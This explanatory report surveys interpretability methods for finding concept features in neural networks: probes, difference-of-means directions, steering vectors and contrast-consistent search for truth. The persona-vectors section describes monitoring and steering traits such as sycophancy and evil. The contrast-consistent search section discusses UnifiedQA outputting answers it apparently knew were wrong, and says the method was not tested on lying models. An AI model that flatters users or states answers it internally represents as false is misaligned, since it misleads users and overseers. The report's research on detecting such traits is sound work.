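# Can interpretability methods find features that stay the same across a model's activations?

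## What is a shared invariant feature?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often look for a quantity inside the network that many different inputs have in common. For example, a number might be high for every French text, whether it is a recipe or a court ruling, and low for every other text. Such a number would be a shared invariant feature. It would be shared because it is high for all French texts, and invariant because nothing about a text except whether it is in French affects it.

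A well-known early case comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions and announced in early 2021. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in one of CLIP's last layers that responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and an image of the written word "spider", even though the pixels of these pictures have almost nothing in common. The paper contrasts this unit with one from an older image classifier, which responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. It also compares the CLIP neurons with human brain cells that Quiroga and colleagues described in 2005, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

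The comparison has critics. Feucht, writing with Bau in *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), points out that CLIP had to map images and captions to their meaning to match them, so the abstraction itself is not very surprising. It is more surprising that some of it is found in single neurons. Feucht adds that one of the 2005 study's authors now doubts that line of work.

### Activations, neurons and directions

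Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The list that a layer computes for an input x is called the activation, h(x). A language model computes one such list at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron is one entry in the list. Feucht and Bau give an example in which the previous layer has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. Many networks then set negative results to zero, but this result is positive, so the neuron's value stays 0.666. The neuron's value varies with the input even though its weights stay fixed after training.

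A direction is also a fixed list of weights, but one that a researcher applies from outside in order to get a single score from a whole activation. The standard form is the linear readout:

f(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here w · h(x) is the sum of the activation's entries, each multiplied by its matching weight, and b is a constant that shifts where the score crosses zero. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons whose average activation on inputs about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose a researcher uses these averages as w and sets b to −0.4. An input with activation (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) then scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 − 0.4 = 0.30, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores −0.32. Positive scores mean "cat" and negative scores mean "no cat". A single neuron is the special case in which w has a 1 at one position and zeros everywhere else.

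Researchers disagree on what "feature" means. Some use the word for a component of the model, and others for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits as possible meanings, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. To avoid this confusion, this report distinguishes concepts from features. A concept is a property as people define it, by a rule in words or by labelled examples. A feature is a quantity computed from the activations, such as a neuron's value or the score of a direction, that has been proposed to represent a property of the input.

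It is hard to decide which quantities should count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered calling any function of the input a feature. Arbitrary mixtures would then qualify, whereas Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, wanted a definition that separates a car detector from a "car and cat detector". Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude any that nobody has described yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network may depend on. Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. More recently, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature to affect the model's behaviour as well as predict the concept.

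### Shared and invariant

A feature is active on an input when its value passes a chosen threshold. It is shared if it is active on all inputs that have the concept, and invariant if its value does not move when the topic, the language or the format changes while the concept stays the same. (If the concept is itself a language, as with French, then of course only the other things can vary.)

Two standard measures turn this into something that can be counted. Recall is the fraction of inputs with the concept on which the feature is active. Precision is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active that really have the concept. Suppose that 100 texts out of 1,000 are in French. Three invented features might give these counts:

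| What the feature follows | French, active | French, inactive | Not French, active | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96 | 4 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| French legal texts only | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Any Romance language | 100 | 0 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

All the French texts share the Romance-language feature, but it would make a poor French detector because it also responds to other Romance languages. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched language models for neurons that each match one of over 100 concepts, and used precision and recall to diagnose imperfect matches. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns.

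A feature can have high overall recall and precision without being invariant. It can pass the threshold on every French text and still be three times as high on novels as on weather reports. To detect such differences, a researcher has to hold the concept fixed, change one other thing at a time, and compare the values, or at least calculate recall and precision separately for each topic and format. The result also depends on the choice of texts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for language neurons using the proceedings of the European Parliament, but parliamentary speeches alone cannot show how a neuron behaves on song lyrics. They later recorded the neurons they had found on larger collections of text.

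CLIP's neurons do less well on this stricter test than the Spider-Man pictures suggest. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand to study a neuron for Donald Trump. Of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% had to do with him. Precision is therefore high at this very strict threshold, but recall is unknown, because pictures of Trump may also fall below it. At lower values the neuron responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so its value roughly tracks how closely an image is associated with Trump rather than whether it shows him. Invariance across languages was also limited. A neuron for positive words responded to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

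Results from 2026 on language models are similarly mixed. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports on classifiers identifying which of 18 concepts an input expressed after its form changed. The best accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. However, similarities between activations correlated much more strongly with surface form (about 0.43 to 0.53) than with the concept (0.20 at best). *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which compares English with Chinese sentences, concludes that how much such distant languages share concepts depends heavily on how a model was trained. A claim of invariance is therefore of little use unless it lists the changes tested.

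### Four ways for a concept to be in a network

"The network has the concept of French" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

The weakest meaning is that the concept is *present*, meaning that the activation contains the information in some form. Any classifier, however complex, can establish this by predicting the concept from the activations of new inputs better than chance. Correct behaviour also suggests it. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's post about its CLIP work, reports that the model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron, did not find one, and concluded that the information had to be elsewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction or a more complex shape. Presence alone is a weak finding, since the raw pixels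 contain the information too.

A concept is *readable* if a linear readout recovers it. To establish this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from activations, on human-labeled examples and check that it keeps its accuracy on inputs it was not trained on. A concept can be present in the activations without being readable. For example, suppose two neurons are each either 0 or 1, and the concept is "exactly one of them is on". The two values determine whether the concept applies. But a linear readout f is a weighted sum of the two values plus a constant, so f(1,0) + f(0,1) always equals f(0,0) + f(1,1). It therefore cannot be positive for both inputs where the concept applies and negative for both inputs where it doesn't.

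A *dedicated* unit meets a still stronger standard, in which a single unit, such as a neuron, stands for the concept. The unit must have high precision and high recall by itself on a wide range of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that came close for French, but warned that such a claim is extremely difficult to prove. Proving it requires defining what counts as French (the neuron also responded to French names in texts in other languages) and ruling out rare triggers among billions of tokens. Dedicated units also seem to be the exception for many kinds of concept. According to Goh and colleagues, CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognises. It represents them through combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron helps to represent Mike Pence.

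Finally, a concept is *used* if changing it changes the output as the concept predicts. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change an activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. One common intervention sets a neuron to zero. Another adds a multiple of a direction w, which replaces h(x) with h(x) + αw and moves the readout by α times the squared length of w. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in a model with 70 million parameters, prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and was nearly unchanged on other texts, as expected if the model uses the neuron for French. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, setting a single French neuron to zero changed the error by only 0.2%. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier that lost 9 to 10% of its accuracy on ski resorts after researchers removed one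 "snow" unit. They also describe an image generator in which switching on "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so a unit's effect can depend on the surrounding image.

The most common mistake is to assume that a model uses a feature because the feature can be read from its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. The results of interventions can also be misread. After researchers disable part of a language model, later parts can partly make up for the loss, so a small effect does not prove that the model wasn't using that part. A large effect can mislead too. In an example Hu and colleagues give, suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once because it disturbs other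 circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

### Why many researchers search directions

Researchers can't simply find each concept by going through neurons one by one, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to properties that seem unrelated. In a sample of 50 neurons from one layer of CLIP, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. The problem looks worse in some parts of language models. Gurnee and colleagues searched early layers for neurons that respond to particular two-word expressions. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but tests on more text showed that the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of other word combinations. One was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Nobody can tell from such a neuron's value alone which of its triggers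 was in the text.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. If two neighbouring features in the pentagon are both fully active, reading off one gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. This error is tolerable as long as few features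 are active together. Gurnee and colleagues saw something like this in a real language model, where the summed values of three polysemantic neurons picked out "social security" almost perfectly. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, citing a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

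Directions have another advantage in parts of a network where single entries have no particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. If an invertible matrix mixed all the entries and the next layer's weights undid the mixing, the model would compute exactly the same outputs. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

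Three problems remain, and they call for different evidence. The first is how to search. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between starting from a concept and looking for the component that matches it, and splitting the network into components before asking what each one does. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, take the latter approach. The second problem is how to check a candidate, since either approach can turn up a feature that fits the examples studied but fails on others. The third is whether there must be anything to find. Searching alone cannot settle this, as the missing San Francisco neuron shows, because a failed search may mean that the search was in the wrong place or that no single quantity in the network corresponds to the words.

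## How can a feature that has already been named be found?

If researchers can already name a concept, they can search for it with labelled examples. They collect inputs that have the concept and others that lack it, run the model on them, and record an activation for each. They then fit a direction that gives higher scores to inputs with the concept, and test it on held-out inputs. Researchers have searched this way for parts of speech, historical facts, moods and the state of an Othello board.

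### From examples to a direction

The examples with and without the concept make up a contrast set. The simplest way to get a direction from one is the difference of means:

w = (mean of h(x) over inputs with the concept) − (mean of h(x) over inputs without it)

Suppose a layer has only two entries and the concept is "French". The table gives the activations for four texts and their scores w · h(x) under two possible directions.

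| Text | Activation | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, sport | (2, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| French, law | (2, −1) | 4 | 2 |
| English, sport | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| English, law | (0, −1) | 0 | −2 |

With all four texts in the contrast set, the French activations average (2, 0) and the English ones (0, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Topic cancels out because each language has one text on sport and one on law. If the researcher had only the French sports text and the English legal text, the difference would be (2, 1) − (0, −1) = (2, 2). This direction separates the two texts it was computed from by 8 points, twice as far as (2, 0) does, but it gives the French legal text and the English sports text the same score, 2, so no threshold can separate them.

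The model is identical in both cases, so the choice of examples determines which properties affect the score. A researcher who wants a direction that is invariant to topic has to vary topic independently of language. If topic is only partly balanced across the languages, the direction is only partly invariant to it. For example, if three of every four French texts are about sport and three of every four English texts are about law, the difference of means is (2, 1), and a change of topic still moves the score by 2.

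A logistic probe uses the same examples differently. It turns the linear readout into a probability that the input has the concept:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h(x) + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the right answers. The last term penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit whenever a direction separates the examples perfectly.

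On the three-to-one collection, a logistic probe with a very small penalty points almost exactly along (1, 0) and ignores topic, because language alone separates the texts by the widest margin. With a very large penalty, it points along (2, 1), like the difference of means. But if the only examples are French sport and English law, the probe points along (2, 2) whatever the penalty. Testing on new inputs will reveal this problem only if they include the combinations missing from the training examples, French law and English sport.

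### A search for 512 concepts

In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, February 2026), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues apply this kind of search to 512 concepts. They had described their method in *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), where they trained a recursive feature machine on the activations of each layer. This predictor can be nonlinear but still yields directions.

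The machine scores a new activation f(h) by comparing it with the labelled ones and giving more weight to those nearby. The next step is to calculate, at each example, how fast the score changes as each entry of the activation changes. This list of rates is the gradient, ∇f. Multiplying each gradient by itself, entry by entry in every combination, and averaging over the n examples gives a matrix:

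M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The method then uses M to redefine distance, giving more weight to differences along influential directions, and repeats the procedure. It takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which M is strongest, as the direction for the concept.

If f is a linear readout, its gradient is w everywhere and the method returns the direction of w. No linear readout can recover the concept "exactly one of two neurons is on", but the function f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab can. For this function, M averaged over the four possible inputs is the identity matrix, which has no strongest direction. The machine can therefore detect some concepts for which no single direction exists.

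Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, reran the search on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Radhakrishnan also worked on the *Science* study. The 512 concepts fall into five classes: fears, places someone might love, people to imitate, fields of expertise, and moods. The contrast set for each concept has 400 prompts that ask for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." The researchers record the activation at a token near the end that all the prompts share.

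The researchers test a direction by adding it to the activations at nearly every layer while the model answers five questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges whether each answer shows the concept. The researchers try several strengths and keep the best result for each question, which raises the scores. A high score means that some strength worked, but a user would still have to find that strength.

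The table gives average scores for four ways of fitting the direction. Linear regression is a probe that predicts the label itself, 0 or 1, rather than a probability. The first column of scores uses the token that the *Science* study used for every concept.

| Method | Same token throughout | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3% | 78.2% |
| Logistic probe | 44.6% | 69.7% |
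| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% |

The recursive feature machine scores highest in both columns, but changing the token affects the results more than switching from the difference of means to the machine. Results also vary widely between classes. With the original token, the machine scored 99.0% on moods but only 10.3% on fears. Recording two tokens earlier raised the score for fears to 74.5% and lowered the score for fields of expertise from 54.7% to 36.3%. A researcher who tried only the original token might have concluded that the model had no direction for most fears, so a failed supervised search is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

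Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, to choose the token at each layer that drew most on the prefix. They then used the same weights to correct the labels. A prefix about fear of snakes should strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?", so labeling both prompts 1 makes little sense. Replacing the 1s with the amount of attention to the prefix raised the machine's score to 94.8% and that of linear regression to 83.5%.

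The contrast sets have a weakness like the one in the French example. Prompts with the prefix are longer than the others and also ask the model to play a role, so part of the fitted direction may reflect role-play or length rather than fear of marriage. Davarmanesh and colleagues note that activations can differ for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the position of a token. Comparing a prefix about fear of marriage with one about fear of snakes would keep the role-play constant. The questions give some protection, since an answer that merely plays a role shouldn't count as fear of marriage, but a direction can pass this test and still represent other things as well.

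### Does the direction work elsewhere?

Two directions that do about equally well on familiar inputs can behave very differently on new ones. In 2025, Beaglehole and colleagues compared a logistic probe with a recursive feature machine at detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), using each method's best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In question answering, the logistic probe was right 92.8% of the time and the machine 91.6%. When they applied the directions learned from question answering to a broader set of hallucinations, accuracy fell to 82.0% for the machine and 71.0% for the logistic probe, which had learned much more that was specific to question answering. The gap was wider on F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The machine scored 0.67 and the logistic probe 0.24.

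Translation is a stricter test of invariance because it changes nearly every word. In the *Science* study, directions learned from English prompts also steered models in other languages, which suggests that the directions do not depend on English vocabulary. *Beyond Language* found that similarities between whole activations follow surface form much more than the concept. The two findings are compatible because an activation has thousands of entries, and a direction that carries the concept can work in several languages even if most of the activation differs between them. However, successful steering does not show that the direction gives equal scores to an English text and its translation.

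According to UC San Diego's announcement of the study, the researchers did not test closed commercial models, but among the models they did test, newer and larger ones were easier to steer.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues in Anthropic's Fellows Program, extends the approach to character traits. It turns a written description of a trait into contrasting prompts and uses the difference in activations as a direction. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* explains that the researchers compare activations when the model displays a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination, with activations when it doesn't.

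This saves people from labeling texts by hand, but the result depends on how well the prompts isolate the trait. If a model's evil answers are also more theatrical than its ordinary ones, the difference of means will include theatricality too. Researchers can again vary the other property independently, for example by including harmless answers that are theatrical and evil answers in a flat tone.

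According to VentureBeat, the vectors are meant both to monitor traits and to control them. These uses need separate tests. For monitoring, the direction's score has to rise when the trait appears, including in conversations unlike the contrasting prompts. For control, adding or subtracting the direction has to change how strongly the model displays the trait. VentureBeat also notes that undesirable traits can come from a user's prompts or as a side effect of training. A vector fitted to prompted traits would need a separate check on traits produced by training, since the two might look different in the activations.

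### Has the probe found the concept or learned it?

The main objection to supervised search is that a probe can learn a concept that the model does not use. The probe may memorise which inputs have which labels, or the concept may be easy to read from the activations even though the rest of the model does not use it.

A probe might seem to detect verbs when it has only learned to recognise individual words. For example, it could link the activation for "walk" to the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). The best-known test for this kind of memorising comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

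Hewitt and Liang therefore built a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

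| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large one did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorising much harder. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by randomly switching off parts of them during training, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the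 second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may arise because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure, pointing out that the real task and the random control task differ in more than the meaning of their labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in a control task, so the ideal solution to the control task is simply to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its result on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels must be absent from the activations.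 If an activation identifies the word, it already contains what is needed to look up the word's random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the fewest bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is short when the probe has found a simple rule, because any exceptions it memorises take extra bits to describe. The measure therefore accounts for both accuracy and complexity, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe's size by hand.

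Researchers still use selectivity. Barez and colleagues take a high value to mean that the activations encode the property, and a low value to mean that it is unclear what the probe relied on. The criticisms suggest that a high value rules out only the shortcut that the control task imitates. A probe could also use position in a text as a shortcut, which a control task that gives words random labels would not detect.

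*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to this problem. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model recover when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation from the same position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat the stricter control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success. In the French example, the corresponding control would shuffle the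 language labels among sports texts and, separately, among legal texts.

### What interventions add

Simple probes and good controls address the concern that a probe is memorising, but only interventions can show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The steering scores above come from interventions. MIT News quotes Radhakrishnan as saying that language models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed".

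The steering results show that the rest of the model can respond to a direction when someone adds it, but not that the model relies on that direction when it writes about fear or marriage without interference. One could test this by removing the direction from the model's activations on inputs that already contain the concept, much as Gurnee and colleagues set French neurons to zero.

A failed intervention can also mislead, because the best direction for reading a concept isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose c is 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others, n is an unrelated quantity such as text length, and the activation is (c + n, n). The direction (1, −1) reads the concept perfectly, since (c + n) − n = c. But switching the concept on changes the activation by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead would also lower the second entry, as if the text had become shorter. A logistic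 probe can learn the reading direction, whereas the difference of means gives (1, 0) if n has the same average in both groups. In the steering scores, the logistic probe did slightly better than the difference of means with the original token but worse with the token chosen by attention.

Steering can also succeed with the wrong direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) warned in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that a steering vector may not match the intended concept, because it can pick up accidental features of the prompts. In the French example, adding the badly chosen direction (2, 2) to the English legal text's activation, (0, −1), gives (2, 1), the activation of the French sports text. If the rest of the model uses both entries, the output changes from English to French and from law to sport. A judge who checks only whether the output is French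 would still accept the direction, so evaluations also need to check for unwanted changes.

Sometimes there are no unwanted changes to find. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that behaviour does not identify a unique steering vector, even across diverse sets of prompts. If later layers ignored the second entry, adding (2, 0) and adding (2, 2) would produce the same output for every prompt, so no behavioural test could show which direction stood for French. Labelled texts still could, because the French legal text and the English sports text score 4 and 0 with (2, 0), but both score 2 with (2, 2).

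## Can truth be found in a model by its logical properties alone?

People can easily label whether a text is in French, but they can label a statement as true or false only if they know how to check it. A probe trained on their labels may also end up predicting what people believe instead of what is true. Some researchers have therefore tried to do without labels by writing down the logical properties of truth and looking for a feature inside the model that has them.

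### Searching by relations

Hänni describes the general method in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A researcher picks one or more related concepts and lists the relations the concepts must satisfy. The researcher then turns these relations into a loss, a number that is small when a candidate feature satisfies them and large when it doesn't, and searches the model's features for those with the smallest loss. Supervised search is the special case in which the only relation is that the feature must match the labels.

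The idea resembles Ramsification, which defines a theory's unfamiliar terms by the statements in which they appear. Suppose a theory consists of three statements: electrons have charge, charged things tickle, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard of electrons or charge can choose the meanings that make the most of these statements true. Contrived meanings might do this just as well as the intended ones, so Hänni suggests considering only features that a trained network has learned, which it presumably learned because they were useful.

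The essay proposes several such searches. A network that predicts how a physical system changes might contain a quantity that stays constant over time but differs between systems, as energy does. A model's preferences between gambles might satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. But Hänni warns that the expected value of *any* quantity satisfies those axioms, so this search could return expected rainfall as easily as the model's preferences. Nobody had run the new experiments when the essay appeared, and the existing results were about truth.

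### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The researchers write out each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−), so one version must be true and the other false. They record the model's activation for each version. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", because otherwise a probe could just detect the last word.

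The probe p has the same form as a logistic probe and turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the statement is true. Since there are no labels, training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term. It requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, so the probe can't call both versions true or both false. A probe could satisfy this term by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence term, min{p(x+), p(x−)}², requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. The confidence term is not enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by answering 0 every time.

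| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A probe that gives 0.9 to every true statement has the same loss as one that gives 0.9 to every false statement, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure, which uses a little information from the labels.

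Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made the two possible answers equally frequent. A logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

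Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. Most models handled these well, but the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have had the right answer internally while outputting the wrong one. The unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false statements in it, because a footnote reports that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions had correct answers. Burns and colleagues did not test the method on models that were lying.

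Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task. They had argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy the same consistency properties as truth.

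### Why the relations are too weak

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this last argument fails. Let g be any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with g = 1 for yes and g = 0 for no. Now take a probe with p(x+) = g and p(x−) = 1 − g. Its consistency term is

[g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = [g − g]² = 0

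and its confidence term is

min{g, 1 − g}² = 0

because either g or 1 − g is always 0. The probe's final answer to the question is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which is (g + g)/2 = g. So this probe reports whether the number of letters is even, and no probe can have a lower loss. For n questions there are 2ⁿ ways of assigning yes and no, and the loss treats all of them as equally good. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be converted into one that reports g instead, with exactly the same loss. (For this proof they used a version of the loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.)

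The proof shows that such probes exist, but training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. Both versions of a question have the same number of letters, so a direction that only detects g would give them the same score. To give them opposite scores, the probe needs a quantity that depends on the combination of g and the answer, such as one that is positive for "even, Yes" and "odd, No" and negative for the other two combinations. The proof does not guarantee that a model's activations contain such a quantity.

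Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised methods for finding truth often find other features instead. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by the word "positive" or "negative". On these prompts, the methods could tell good reviews from bad ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many runs of one method, contrast-consistent search, predicted the added word perfectly, and whether a run did so depended only on the probe's random starting weights.

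In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, again chosen at random: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, so this result doesn't prove that the probe tracks what Alice believes.

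That explanation does not work for another experiment, in which Alice's opinion of the texts being classified never appeared. Alice first labelled the topics of a few short example texts, always mislabelling those about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes then classified new texts. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they did relatively well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answers here.

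T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training in following instructions, was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. A logistic probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations, but the unsupervised methods picked up whatever stood out most there.

This also suggests that the original method's success seems to come mostly from comparing pairs, rather than from using probabilities that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues had tried a method that doesn't use such probabilities. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, only about one point lower than the original method's. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree far more often than independent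 methods with the same accuracy would. The two versions of a question are nearly identical, so unless something else interferes, truth is the most prominent difference between them.

Hänni proposes stronger relations, adding rules for "and", for valid inferences and for probabilities. These would exclude the letter-counting probe, because if A and B each have an even number of letters, the three letters of "and" make the total for "A and B" odd. But they would not exclude a feature that tracks a consistent set of false beliefs. If Alice believes that Paris is in Italy and draws all the right conclusions from this, a feature that tracks her beliefs satisfies every law of logic. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to have many features of this kind, since predicting text from the internet requires some grasp of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.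 If there were only a few, researchers could list them all, but they would need information that logic doesn't provide to work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

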